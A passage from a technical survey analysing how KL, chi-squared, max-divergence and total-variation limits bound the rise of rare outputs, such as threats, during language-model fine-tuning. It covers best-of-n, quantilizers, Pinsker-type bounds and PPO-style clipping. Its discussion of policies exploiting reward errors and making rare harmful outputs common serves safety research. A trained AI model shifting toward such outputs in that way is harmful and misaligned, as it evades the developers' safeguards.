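A better proof would hardly improve the bound. Suppose a policy gives just over a tenth of its outputs to an event with reference probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and scales down the rest proportionally. Its KL divergence is 10 nats, and the ratio inside the event is about e¹⁰¹. Deleting a tenth of the policy's outputs still leaves part of the event, with the same ratio. Jain and Nayak study the equivalent question for quantum states. They replace KL with the *observational divergence*, which for ordinary probabilities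 is the largest value of p · log₂(p/ε) over all events, where p and ε are an event's probabilities under the policy and the reference. They show that the resulting bound's dependence on this divergence is optimal up to a constant factor.

The theorem gives a tighter bound when KL is small and η is large. If a policy's KL from the reference is one nat, at least half of its outputs are no more than about 15 times as likely as they were under the reference. At ten nats, this bound rises to a billion.

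KL is a better guide to the ratio over many independent draws than over a single draw, because the log-ratios average out. Regula and colleagues use the *smooth max-divergence*, the smallest max-divergence among distributions within a chosen distance of π. They cite the known result that for n independent draws, the smooth max-divergence divided by n approaches KL as n grows. The log-ratio of a series is the sum of the log-ratios of its draws, and by the law of large numbers this sum is usually close to n · KL.

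### Chi-squared and Rényi limits

Other divergences lie between the average log-ratio and the worst-case ratio. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

D_α(π||π_ref) = 1/(α−1) · ln Σ π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α), summed over all outputs y.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1 and the max-divergence as α goes to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that it never decreases as α increases.

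The divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the sum of (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y) over all outputs. The quantity 1 + χ² is also the average ratio π/π_ref over outputs drawn from π. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, which shrinks very large ratios to modest numbers, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. This gives the ordering

KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln M.

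In the toy model, the three values are 0.298, 0.976 and 2.303 nats.

For a rare event A, merging all outputs into "in A" and "not in A" shows that χ² is at least (p−ε)²/(ε(1−ε)). If χ² is at most c, the probability of A is therefore at most ε + √(c · ε(1−ε)), which is close to √(cε) for small ε. For one rare action among several common ones, Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the same two rates as Aigner-Horev and colleagues: √ε under a chi-squared limit and 1/ln(1/ε) under a KL limit. Neither rate depends on the number of common actions.

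The next table compares three divergences, each limited to one nat. For order 2 this means χ² ≤ 1.72, and for the max-divergence it means a ratio of at most 2.72.

| Reference probability ε | KL ≤ 1 | Order 2 ≤ 1 | Max-divergence ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.00027% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 0.0041% | 0.00000027% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 0.00013% | 0.00000000027% |

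For any order α above 1, a limit on the divergence of order α keeps the reachable probability to at most a constant times ε^(1−1/α). When α is close to 1, the exponent is so small that the bound only matters for extremely rare events.

Chi-squared also gives a much tighter version of the substate theorem, because Markov's inequality now applies to the ratio instead of its logarithm. The share of π's outputs with a ratio above r is at most (1 + χ²)/r. If the order-2 divergence is 10 nats, deleting a tenth of the outputs leaves a policy whose ratio is at most about 245,000, whereas the bound for 10 nats of KL was 10⁴⁵. Regula and colleagues tighten general inequalities of this kind between the smooth max-divergence and Rényi divergences of every order above 1, including for quantum states.

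The choice of divergence can reverse which of two changes is larger. Russo illustrates the geometry with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the same as in the toy model. Moving all probability onto one of the common outputs gives χ² = 1.04 and a KL of 0.71 nats. Raising the rare output to 0.20 gives χ² = 1.65 and a KL of 0.30 nats. Under chi-squared, a policy that makes a rare answer common has therefore changed more than one that settles on a single ordinary answer, while KL gives the opposite order.

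Russo analyses *success conditioning*, a common recipe that samples outputs, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Carried out exactly, the recipe gives the policy the largest improvement, to a first approximation, that is possible under a limit on its chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. The data determine the size of this limit, which is loose when actions differ widely in how often they lead to success and so tight when they hardly differ that the policy barely moves. In Russo's example, the starting policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of success conditioning raises overall success from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

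For a language model, success conditioning produces the reference policy's distribution conditioned on success, so the worst-case ratio is at most one divided by the reference's success rate. A response can become at most twice as likely if half of the reference's responses succeed, and at most a million times as likely if one in a million does.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for a chi-squared penalty on different grounds. They study training on a fixed set of human comparisons, where the learned reward is accurate on the reference's outputs but may be wrong elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error under a new policy π is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference, where 1 + χ² is the average ratio under π.

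For example, suppose the reward is wrong by 100 on a one-in-a-million event and correct everywhere else. The root-mean-square error under the reference is then 0.1. If 1 + χ² = 4, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2. But a policy limited only to one nat of KL can raise the event's probability to 9.5%, which makes its average error 9.5.

The same contrast appears when training uses a penalty. Let R be the range of possible rewards and β the penalty coefficient. Huang and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty can have ratios as high as about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term to the penalty lowers this maximum to 1 + R/β, up to constant factors. For R/β = 10, that is roughly 22,000 against 11. With the KL penalty alone, doubling an output's ratio takes an extra reward of β · ln 2, however high the ratio already is. With the chi-squared term added, doubling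 it from 10 to 20 takes an extra reward of β · ln 2 + 10β.

The χPO algorithm modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model. χPO adds the ratio itself to DPO's log-ratio and clips extreme values. It still needs the log-ratio because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that links rewards to ratios.

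Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose average ratio to the reference is moderate, given enough comparisons. They also construct an example in which DPO either exploits errors in the reward or stays too close to the reference, whatever β it uses. However, the error bound for χPO grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They attribute this to the standard model of human preferences, in which a large difference in reward makes the choice almost certain, so the choice gives little information about the size of the difference.

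### Methods with a built-in ratio cap

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. It can return a threat only if at least one of the n draws is a threat, which happens with probability 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. This probability is at most nε, so the worst-case ratio is at most n, however high the reward for threats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns each output, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward. If F is the chance that a reference draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. The reference probability of y is F − F⁻, and Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ is at most n times as large, which gives the same cap.

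Beirami and colleagues also prove that ln n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had given as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. If the reference has just two outputs, each with probability one half, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output has a probability far below 1/n², which is often true of long responses.

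For n = 128, the formula gives 3.86 nats. The table below compares best-of-128 with a policy that has the same KL, all of it from making one event with ε = 10⁻⁶ more likely. The order-2 limit for best-of-n comes from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

| | Best-of-128 | Policy that raises one event |
|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | at most 3.86 | 3.86 |
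| Order-2 divergence (nats) | at most 4.16 | 11.57 |
| Max-divergence (nats) | at most 4.85 | 12.69 |
| Probability of the event | at most 0.0128% | 32.5% |

These two policies would look the same in a log of the KL divergence, but one can produce the event about 2,500 times as often as the other. Best-of-128 spreads its KL over the whole upper end of the reward ranking. Outputs in the top 1% under the reference make up about 72% of what it returns. Its limits under all three divergences lie within one nat of each other, so no small group of outputs accounts for most of the change.

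The cap limits only increases in probability. Best-of-128 almost never returns the lowest-reward outputs, so its KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref||π), can be as high as 122 nats.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based a proposal for safer agents on a ratio cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, called a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution.

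The cap limits how much expected harm can increase. Let c(y) be the cost of action y, where c is any nonnegative function. Since π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for every action, the expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. This bound holds even if the cost function is unknown. The expected cost rises at most tenfold with a 0.1-quantilizer and at most a hundredfold with a 0.01-quantilizer. Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

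Taylor also shows that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any policy with this guarantee. The guarantee must hold for every cost function, including one that assigns a cost of 1 to a single action and 0 to all others. For that function, the bound limits the action's ratio to at most 1/q, so the guarantee for all costs is equivalent to capping every action's ratio at 1/q. To maximise utility under this cap, a policy should give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This policy samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

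A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000, while an arbitrary policy with the same KL can raise it to about 20%. In MIRI's example, an agent might delegate its task to a ruthless maximiser. If the base distribution almost never does this, the quantilizer almost never will either.

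The guarantee limits a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost to ten times that of the base distribution, which may be unacceptable if ordinary actions already have a high expected cost. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cap on the probability ratio applies to each decision, so the caps multiply over several decisions. After ten independent decisions with a 0.1-quantilizer, a sequence of actions can be ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

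### The case against ratio caps

Like the KL cost, a ratio cap applies equally to rare good outputs and rare bad ones. If the reference produces a correct proof once in a million attempts, a cap of 128 limits the proof's probability to at most 0.0128%, and the same limit applies to an equally rare threat. Training on problems that a model almost never solves, as in the GLM-5 recipe, would improve the model little under such a cap.

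Caps do better when the useful outputs are more common than the harmful ones. Suppose a developer wants to raise the probability of a correct solution from one in a thousand to 90%. This needs a ratio of 900, and a cap of 900 limits a one-in-a-million threat to 0.09%. The same improvement needs a KL budget of 5.9 nats, which would allow that threat to reach 48%. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes, from a model of rewards and costs, that quantilizing is best if some fairly common actions are substantially better than average, and that plain imitation is usually better otherwise.

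A cap on the ratio for whole responses also forbids harmless changes of style. If a response has 500 places where the reference chooses evenly between two synonyms, and training shifts each choice to 55% and 45%, the total KL divergence is 2.5 nats. But the response that uses the favoured synonym every time becomes 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, times as likely, which no useful cap would permit. A developer could instead cap the ratio for chosen events, such as threats, but this protects only against harms that someone has listed and can recognise.

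The worst-case ratio is also harder to measure than KL. Samples from π are enough to estimate KL, but the worst-case ratio is a maximum over all outputs, including those that don't appear in the samples. Suppose training raises one output's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ and barely changes any others. The worst-case ratio is then a million, but a batch of 10,000 samples from π has only a 1% chance of including that output, and every other log-ratio in the batch is almost exactly zero.

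Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers cap, by construction, the ratio of any output's probability to its probability under the reference policy, but a cap of M takes about M reference samples for every output. Training a network to imitate best-of-n avoids the repeated sampling but loses the cap, because nothing limits the ratio for outputs that were never sampled in training. Clipping per-token ratios during training does not cap the ratio for a whole response either.

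Sampling can still support a weaker claim, though one much stronger than Markov's inequality gives. If 3,000 independent samples from π all have log-ratios below t, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of the policy's outputs have log-ratios above t. If the model produces a million outputs a day, up to a thousand of them could still have ratios of any size.

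## Pinsker-type bounds and total variation

The exact maximum for p depends on ε, which developers often don't know. They can still use the KL divergence alone to bound how much training has changed the probability of any event. They usually do this by first bounding total variation, a distance that appears in many guarantees for reinforcement learning. These bounds work well for common events but are far too loose for rare ones. A limit on total variation itself also constrains rare outputs less than a KL limit does.

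### Total variation

The *total variation* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV = max |π(A) − π_ref(A)| over all events A = ½ Σ |π(y) − π_ref(y)|, summed over all outputs y.

The event whose probability differs most between the two policies is the set of all outputs that training made more probable. In the toy model, that set contains only the third output, whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.20, so the total variation is 0.18. Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike KL, does not depend on the order of the two policies.

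The definition immediately bounds the probability of any event:

p ≤ ε + TV.

The expected value of any score of an output between 0 and 1 is also at most TV higher under π than under the reference. Total variation measures how well an observer can tell the policies apart from one output. If a fair coin flip decides which policy writes the output, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 59% in the toy model.

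### Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

*Pinsker's inequality* converts a KL divergence into a bound on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For the toy model, with a KL of 0.298 nats, it gives 0.39, about twice the true value of 0.18.

The proof reduces the problem to a yes-or-no event. Let A be the set of outputs that training made more probable, so that p − ε = TV. Merging outputs cannot increase the divergence, so the KL is at least kl(p||ε). *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes out this step for a family of divergences. It remains to show that kl(p||ε) ≥ 2(p−ε)². As p rises from ε, the binary KL grows at a rate equal to the shift in log-odds. The log-odds ln(p/(1−p)) grow at rate 1/(p(1−p)), which is at least 4 because p(1−p) never exceeds one quarter. The shift is therefore at least 4(p−ε), and integrating this rate from ε to p gives the lower bound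 2(p−ε)².

The log-odds grow at a rate of 4 only at p = 50%. At p = 10⁻⁶ they grow about 250,000 times as fast, but the proof still uses 4.

At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound reaches 1, so from there on it no longer excludes anything. The 8-nat target in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is well beyond that point. The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* stays below 1 for every finite divergence:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

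The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), is lower than Pinsker's bound above about 1.6 nats, but it approaches 1 quickly. It limits total variation to 93% at 2 nats, 99.7% at 5 nats and 99.998% at 10 nats. No valid bound based on KL alone could be much lower. For example, conditioning the reference on an event of probability e⁻¹⁰ gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats and whose total variation distance from it is 99.995%.

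### A refined bound for small probabilities

A refined version of Pinsker's inequality keeps some of what the proof discards. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, states it for two yes-or-no distributions. In the present notation, and without a second term that matters little for rare events, it reads

kl(p||ε) ≥ (p−ε)²/(2 · max(p, ε)).

When training raises the probability of an event, p is the larger of the two. A KL budget of δ then gives (p−ε)² ≤ 2pδ. Solving this quadratic inequality for p − ε gives p − ε ≤ δ + √(δ² + 2εδ), and splitting the square root gives

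p ≤ ε + 2δ + √(2εδ).

Seldin derives a corollary of the same shape, but it bounds the second argument of the binary KL given the first. In the textbook, the first argument is a prediction rule's error rate on a sample and the second is its true error rate. Applied directly to policies, the corollary would bound the reference probability ε given the trained probability p, whereas we need to bound p given ε. The formula still holds when the two are exchanged, but only because the denominator contains the larger probability regardless of the order of the arguments.

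The refined inequality can be loose. If the first argument is zero and the second is a small number q, the true divergence is about q, but the inequality gives only q/2. When the trained policy is the first argument, the bound gets looser as the event gets rarer under the reference policy. Raising an event's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 1% requires 0.082 nats, while the refined inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.005 nats.

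Another refinement takes the event's rarity into account. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, quote a version of Pinsker's inequality by Ordentlich and Weinberger in which the constant depends on the reference distribution. For a single event with ε below one half, it becomes

p ≤ ε + √(δ · (1−2ε)/ln((1−ε)/ε)),

which is close to √(δ/ln(1/ε)) for rare events. In effect, ln(1/ε) replaces the 2 in Pinsker's bound. This works only after merging the outputs into "in A" and "not in A". For a whole policy with many outputs, the constant depends on how close some event comes to a reference probability of one half. Some event usually comes very close, and the inequality then reduces to Pinsker's.

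### The bounds compared

The table shows how high each bound allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise. The folklore bound is (δ + ln 2)/ln(1/ε), and the last column gives the exact maximum from the binary KL.

| KL budget (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Refined Pinsker | Ordentlich–Weinberger | Folklore | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 14% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.29% |
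| 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 100% | 19% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 19.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.998% | 100% | 85% | 77% | 76% |

At 0.02 nats, every approximate bound is at least 13 times too high. The refined Pinsker bound is tighter than the ordinary one only below 0.125 nats, and tighter than the folklore bound only below about 0.026 nats. At 10 nats, only the bounds in the columns that use ln(1/ε) still rule out anything of interest.

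Pinsker's bound is loose here because total variation doesn't account for how rare the event was. Raising an event's probability from 50% to 60% and raising it from 10⁻⁶ to 10% both give a total variation of about 0.10, but the KL divergence is 0.020 nats for the first change and 1.06 for the second. A bound that uses only the KL must hold in both cases, so the case with the smaller KL limits how tight it can be.

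Even the sharpest bound on total variation from KL alone is loose for rare events. Cai and colleagues restate a theorem by Vajda that gives the smallest possible divergence for each total variation. For KL, it implies that the total variation between two policies 2 nats apart can be as high as about 86.5%. This is nearly five times the 18% probability that a one-in-a-million event can reach at the same KL.

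Pinsker's bound is close to exact for common events. If the reference policy refuses a request half the time, a KL budget of 0.02 nats allows the refusal rate to rise to just under 60%, and Pinsker's bound gives 60%. With 0.5 nats, the exact maximum is 95% and the bound is 100%.

For rare events, Pinsker's inequality gives a much stricter KL budget than necessary. Suppose a developer wants to keep a one-in-a-million threat below 1% of outputs. Pinsker's inequality gives a budget of about 0.0002 nats, and the refined version gives 0.005 nats. The exact formula allows 0.082 nats, about 400 times as much as Pinsker. Someone who does not know ε cannot use this larger budget safely, because the same 0.082 nats can raise the probability of a 50% event to about 70%.

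### The missing converse

Pinsker's inequality shows that a small KL divergence implies a small total variation. But Sason and Verdú note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence.

A policy π can be close to the reference in total variation and still have a large KL divergence from it. Suppose the reference gives some output a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and π raises that to 1% and scales the rest down proportionally. The total variation is 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.01 × 1000, minus an entropy term of 0.056, or about 9.9 nats. If the reference probability were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead, the total variation would be the same, but the divergence would be about 1,000 nats. An exact text of about 900 tokens can easily have a probability near e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

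A cap on the worst-case ratio restores a converse. If no output becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference, then

KL ≤ TV · M · ln M/(M−1).

This follows from a theorem in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Binette, 2018). For large M, the bound is approximately TV · ln M, the total variation times the max-divergence. When M = 100 and the total variation is 0.01, the KL is at most 0.047 nats. In the example with e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, ln M is about 995, so the bound is 9.95 nats, almost exactly the true divergence.

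Binette proves a sharper version that also uses m, the smallest ratio of any output:

KL ≤ TV · (m · ln m/(1−m) + M · ln M/(M−1)).

This bound is the best possible in terms of TV, m and M alone, and the toy model attains it. The model's ratios are 0.816 for the two common outputs and 10 for the rare one, and its total variation is 0.18. With these values the formula gives 0.298 nats, which is the model's actual KL. Equality holds because every output has either the smallest ratio or the largest.

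Without a ratio cap, the smallest reference probability of any output, ε_min, can take its place. Sason and Verdú prove that

KL ≤ ln(1 + 2 · TV²/ε_min).

This bound improves an earlier one by Csiszár and Talata by at least a factor of two. It works well when ε_min is not small, but it is weak for text. With ε_min = 10⁻⁴⁸ and a total variation of 0.01, it gives 102 nats. The ratio bound also applies, since no ratio can exceed 1/ε_min, and it gives only 1.1 nats for the same numbers.

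### What to limit in a training update

The difference between ratios and total variation matters for a choice that developers make at every training step. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the standard algorithm, and in its variant GRPO, the current policy generates a batch of responses and is then trained on that batch for several steps. During these steps, the policy π moves away from μ, the policy that generated the responses. PPO computes the ratio π/μ for each sampled token and applies *ratio clipping*, which means it ignores a token once the ratio is outside a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, and the reward would push it further out.

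Clipping is meant to keep learning stable. It limits the distance from the previous policy, whereas the anchor discussed so far limits the distance from the reference.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping limits the wrong quantity. At each token position, the total variation between μ and π is half the average of |π/μ − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. Clipping in effect limits a one-sample estimate of total variation, and this estimate is unreliable when some tokens are very rare. The ratio π/μ for rare tokens fluctuates even when the policy has not changed, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities.

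The objection is that clipping penalises changes to rare tokens too much and changes to common tokens too little. If a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², its ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, but only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, which is still inside the range, although 19% of the total probability has moved.

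KL with the new policy as its first argument ranks these two changes in the same order as total variation. The rare token's rise requires at least 0.036 nats, and the common token's fall requires at least 0.43. The rise to 1% would require more KL than the common token's fall only if the rare token had started below about 10⁻²¹. Starting that low would hardly change the total variation of the rise.

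Qi and colleagues propose *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization* (DPPO), which ignores a token only if the estimated divergence at its position exceeds a threshold and the update would increase that divergence further. Computing the full divergence over the vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single outcome and measures |π − μ| for the sampled token. This is the same yes-or-no reduction as in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, so the estimate never exceeds the true total variation. Another version uses KL with the old policy first. In that order the divergence barely depends on how rare the token was, so both versions constrain rare tokens only weakly.

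With a threshold of 0.15, which later work describes as the recommended value, a token can rise from 10⁻⁶ to about 15% in one batch, provided the batch contains it. With a ratio limit of 1.2, the same rise would take about 66 batches. These counts are rough because neither method strictly enforces its limit, and both only stop pushing tokens that have already crossed it.

The theory behind DPPO gives a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward. The bound is the improvement predicted from the old policy's samples, minus 2ξT(T−1) · TV², where ξ is the largest absolute reward, T is the response length and TV is the largest total variation at any token position. For a reward between 0 and 1, a response of 1,000 tokens and a total variation of 0.001, the subtracted term is about 2, which is more than any possible improvement. The theorem motivates the choice of total variation,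 but the justification for a threshold as high as 0.15 comes from experiments.

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods without any limit collapsed, even at very low learning rates. A method that measured the ratio against probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those that had generated the responses, also collapsed.

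To find the cause of the collapse, they then added the weakest restriction that would prevent it. Ignoring updates in which a low-scoring response had pushed down a token's probability by more than 0.5 was enough, though these were at most 0.5% of updates. The damage in this test came from common tokens that training had made much less likely, which supports the complaint that clipping restrains common tokens too little.

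In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, most of the tokens that clipping affected had probabilities below 0.15. Removing the clip for tokens below 0.1 made training markedly faster. Removing only the upper limit, which restrains increases in probability, kept the outputs varied but brought little extra speed. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning but later made the outputs too uniform. Removing both limits worked best, so the gain did not come just from letting rare tokens become more likely.

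In larger runs on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on competition mathematics than GRPO with a raised upper limit. It also reached higher rewards in two RLHF experiments, though higher scores from a learned reward model can reflect errors in that model. One of the resulting models won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is better evidence of real improvement because a separate model judges the answers.

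Later papers mostly agree on the problem but propose different solutions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses the total-variation limit unchanged. This limit can also be written as a ratio clip whose width is the threshold divided by μ, so the permitted range of ratios widens as the token becomes rarer. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) objects that methods like DPPO still use the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away.

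*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with DPPO, keeps the boundary but replaces the sudden cutoff with a smooth penalty on the squared change in probability. In their 30-billion-parameter model, 7.8% of sampled tokens had probabilities of at most 0.01, so the treatment of rare tokens affects a sizeable part of training. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six settings. Ordinary KL and total-variation penalties did worse, which the researchers attribute to their gradients. Even when a penalty measures a sensible distance, its gradient can push individual tokens according to their probability ratios, or with a force that does not depend on the size of the change.

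In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to using the same threshold at every position, because a change early in a response affects everything that follows. Their method is stricter at the start and also limits the average change accumulated so far. It had the best average scores on three years of the AIME mathematics competition.

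Cai and colleagues dispute the choice of total variation. Its penalty for raising a token's ratio grows at a constant rate, however large the ratio already is. They compared four divergences and three ways of estimating them on an 8-billion-parameter model. Their "atomic" estimate uses only the sampled token's contribution, weighted by its old probability, while the "binary" estimate also includes the contribution of all other tokens, merged into one outcome, as in DPPO.

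| Limit on each update | Mathematics (average score) | Code (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratio clipping (GRPO) | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| Total variation, binary estimate (DPPO) | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| KL, binary estimate | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| KL, atomic estimate | 41.5 | 59.7 |

KL gave the best result, but with the binary estimate, total variation did better in mathematics and KL did better in code. The comparison also used one fixed threshold per divergence instead of tuning each method, and DPPO ran with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.15. It shows more clearly that both choices matter than which divergence is best.

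The best-performing KL limit also takes the old policy as its first argument, and it hardly restrains rare tokens. Its threshold is about 0.22, and a token that rises from 1% to 100% contributes only 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046. The main constraint on such a token was therefore the additional clip at a ratio of 10, which all the runs used.

These experiments measure how fast and how reliably models learn, mostly on problems with checkable answers. They do not test whether a rare harmful output becomes common.

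### Rare outputs under a total-variation limit

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy maximises reward under a limit on its total variation from a trusted policy, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest achievable expected reward. This holds even if the trusted policy is perfectly safe.

The proof moves a little probability from one action to another. Suppose an action is more likely than under the trusted policy, although a better action exists. Taking a small amount of probability from it brings the policy closer to the trusted one by that amount, and giving it to the better action moves the policy away by at most as much. The total variation has not grown, but the expected reward has, so the policy we started with was not optimal.

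The best policy under a total-variation limit therefore takes probability from the outputs with the lowest rewards, gives it all to those with the highest, and leaves the others unchanged. The amount it can move does not depend on how rare the highest-scoring outputs were under the reference policy. If a faulty reward gives one threat the highest score, a total-variation limit of 0.1 allows the threat to reach 10%, whether its reference probability was 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or zero. A KL limit of one nat allows it to reach 9.5% if its reference probability was 10⁻⁶, 0.04% if it was 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and 0% if it was zero.

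Cohen and colleagues conclude that KL is the safer choice, because an outcome that is impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible at any finite KL. They also write that KL regularisation keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely under the base policy. This claim is too strong for outcomes that are merely rare, as the 9.5% for a one-in-a-million threat shows.

A very tight total-variation limit protects against rare outputs. With a limit of 0.001, no event's probability can rise by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and the developer does not need to know ε. But the limit restricts improvements just as tightly. Raising correct solutions from 10% to 60% requires a total variation of at least 0.5, and a limit that loose would allow a one-in-a-million threat to reach 50%. The same improvement is possible with a KL limit of 0.75 nats, which would allow the threat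 to reach 7.3%, or with a ratio cap of 6, which would hold it to six in a million.

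## Adding up the cost over tokens and prompts

The budgets in the earlier tables are totals for one response to one prompt. Training logs often contain averages over tokens, prompts or both, which can make the same change look a thousand times smaller.

### The chain rule

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging this sum over responses drawn from π gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for language models:

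KL(π||π_ref) = average over responses drawn from π of (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T).

Here KL_t is the divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at position t, given the tokens so far, and T is the length of the response.

At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. That is enough to raise a one-in-a-million event to a probability of 76%, even though 0.01 may look negligible in a per-token log. Ziegler and colleagues set their 8-nat target for continuations of 24 tokens, which is 0.33 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the same target would be 0.008 nats per token.

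GRPO's objective divides the sum of a response's KL terms by the response's length, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. It also divides the reward terms by that length, so the trade-off between reward and KL within a response stays the same. But to get the distance from the reference, one has to multiply the average KL by the length.

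Bounds based on KL weaken with length for the same reason. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) bounds how much two models can differ in the average similarity between two responses from the same model. For a fixed KL per token, the bound grows with the square root of the length and becomes useless once the total KL reaches one nat. At 0.01 nats per token, that happens after 100 tokens.

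*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) states that the chain rule also requires the partial responses to come from π. Suppose π chooses one opening 90% of the time and the reference chooses it 10% of the time. The two policies agree on everything after this opening but differ by 5 nats after any other. The total is 1.76 nats for the opening plus 0.1 × 5 for the rest, or 2.26 nats. Measuring the later tokens on text from the reference would weight the 5 nats by 0.9 and give a total of 6.26 nats.

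### Where in a response the cost falls

Conditioning the reference on a threat gives the policy with the lowest KL cost among those that make a threat certain. Let g be the probability, after a given partial response, that the reference would go on to produce a threat. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the ratio of g after that token to g before it, so the token's log-ratio is the change it causes in ln g. Over a whole response, ln g rises from ln ε to 0, so these changes add up to ln(1/ε).

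This shows which tokens account for the KL cost. Suppose the reference writes a certain hostile opening in two of every million responses, continues it into a threat half of the time, and never threatens otherwise. Then ε is 10⁻⁶. The opening raises g from one in a million to one half, which adds 13.1 nats. All later tokens together add only 0.7 nats, because the reference itself continues the opening into a threat half of the time. Averaged over a 500-token response, the cost would be only 0.028 nats per token.

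Some behaviours have no such opening. For example, if the event is one exact text of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one third, every token adds about 1.1 nats of KL, for a total of about 110 nats.

For real events, nobody can calculate g exactly, because that requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) consider g as an ideal guide for finding rare outputs.

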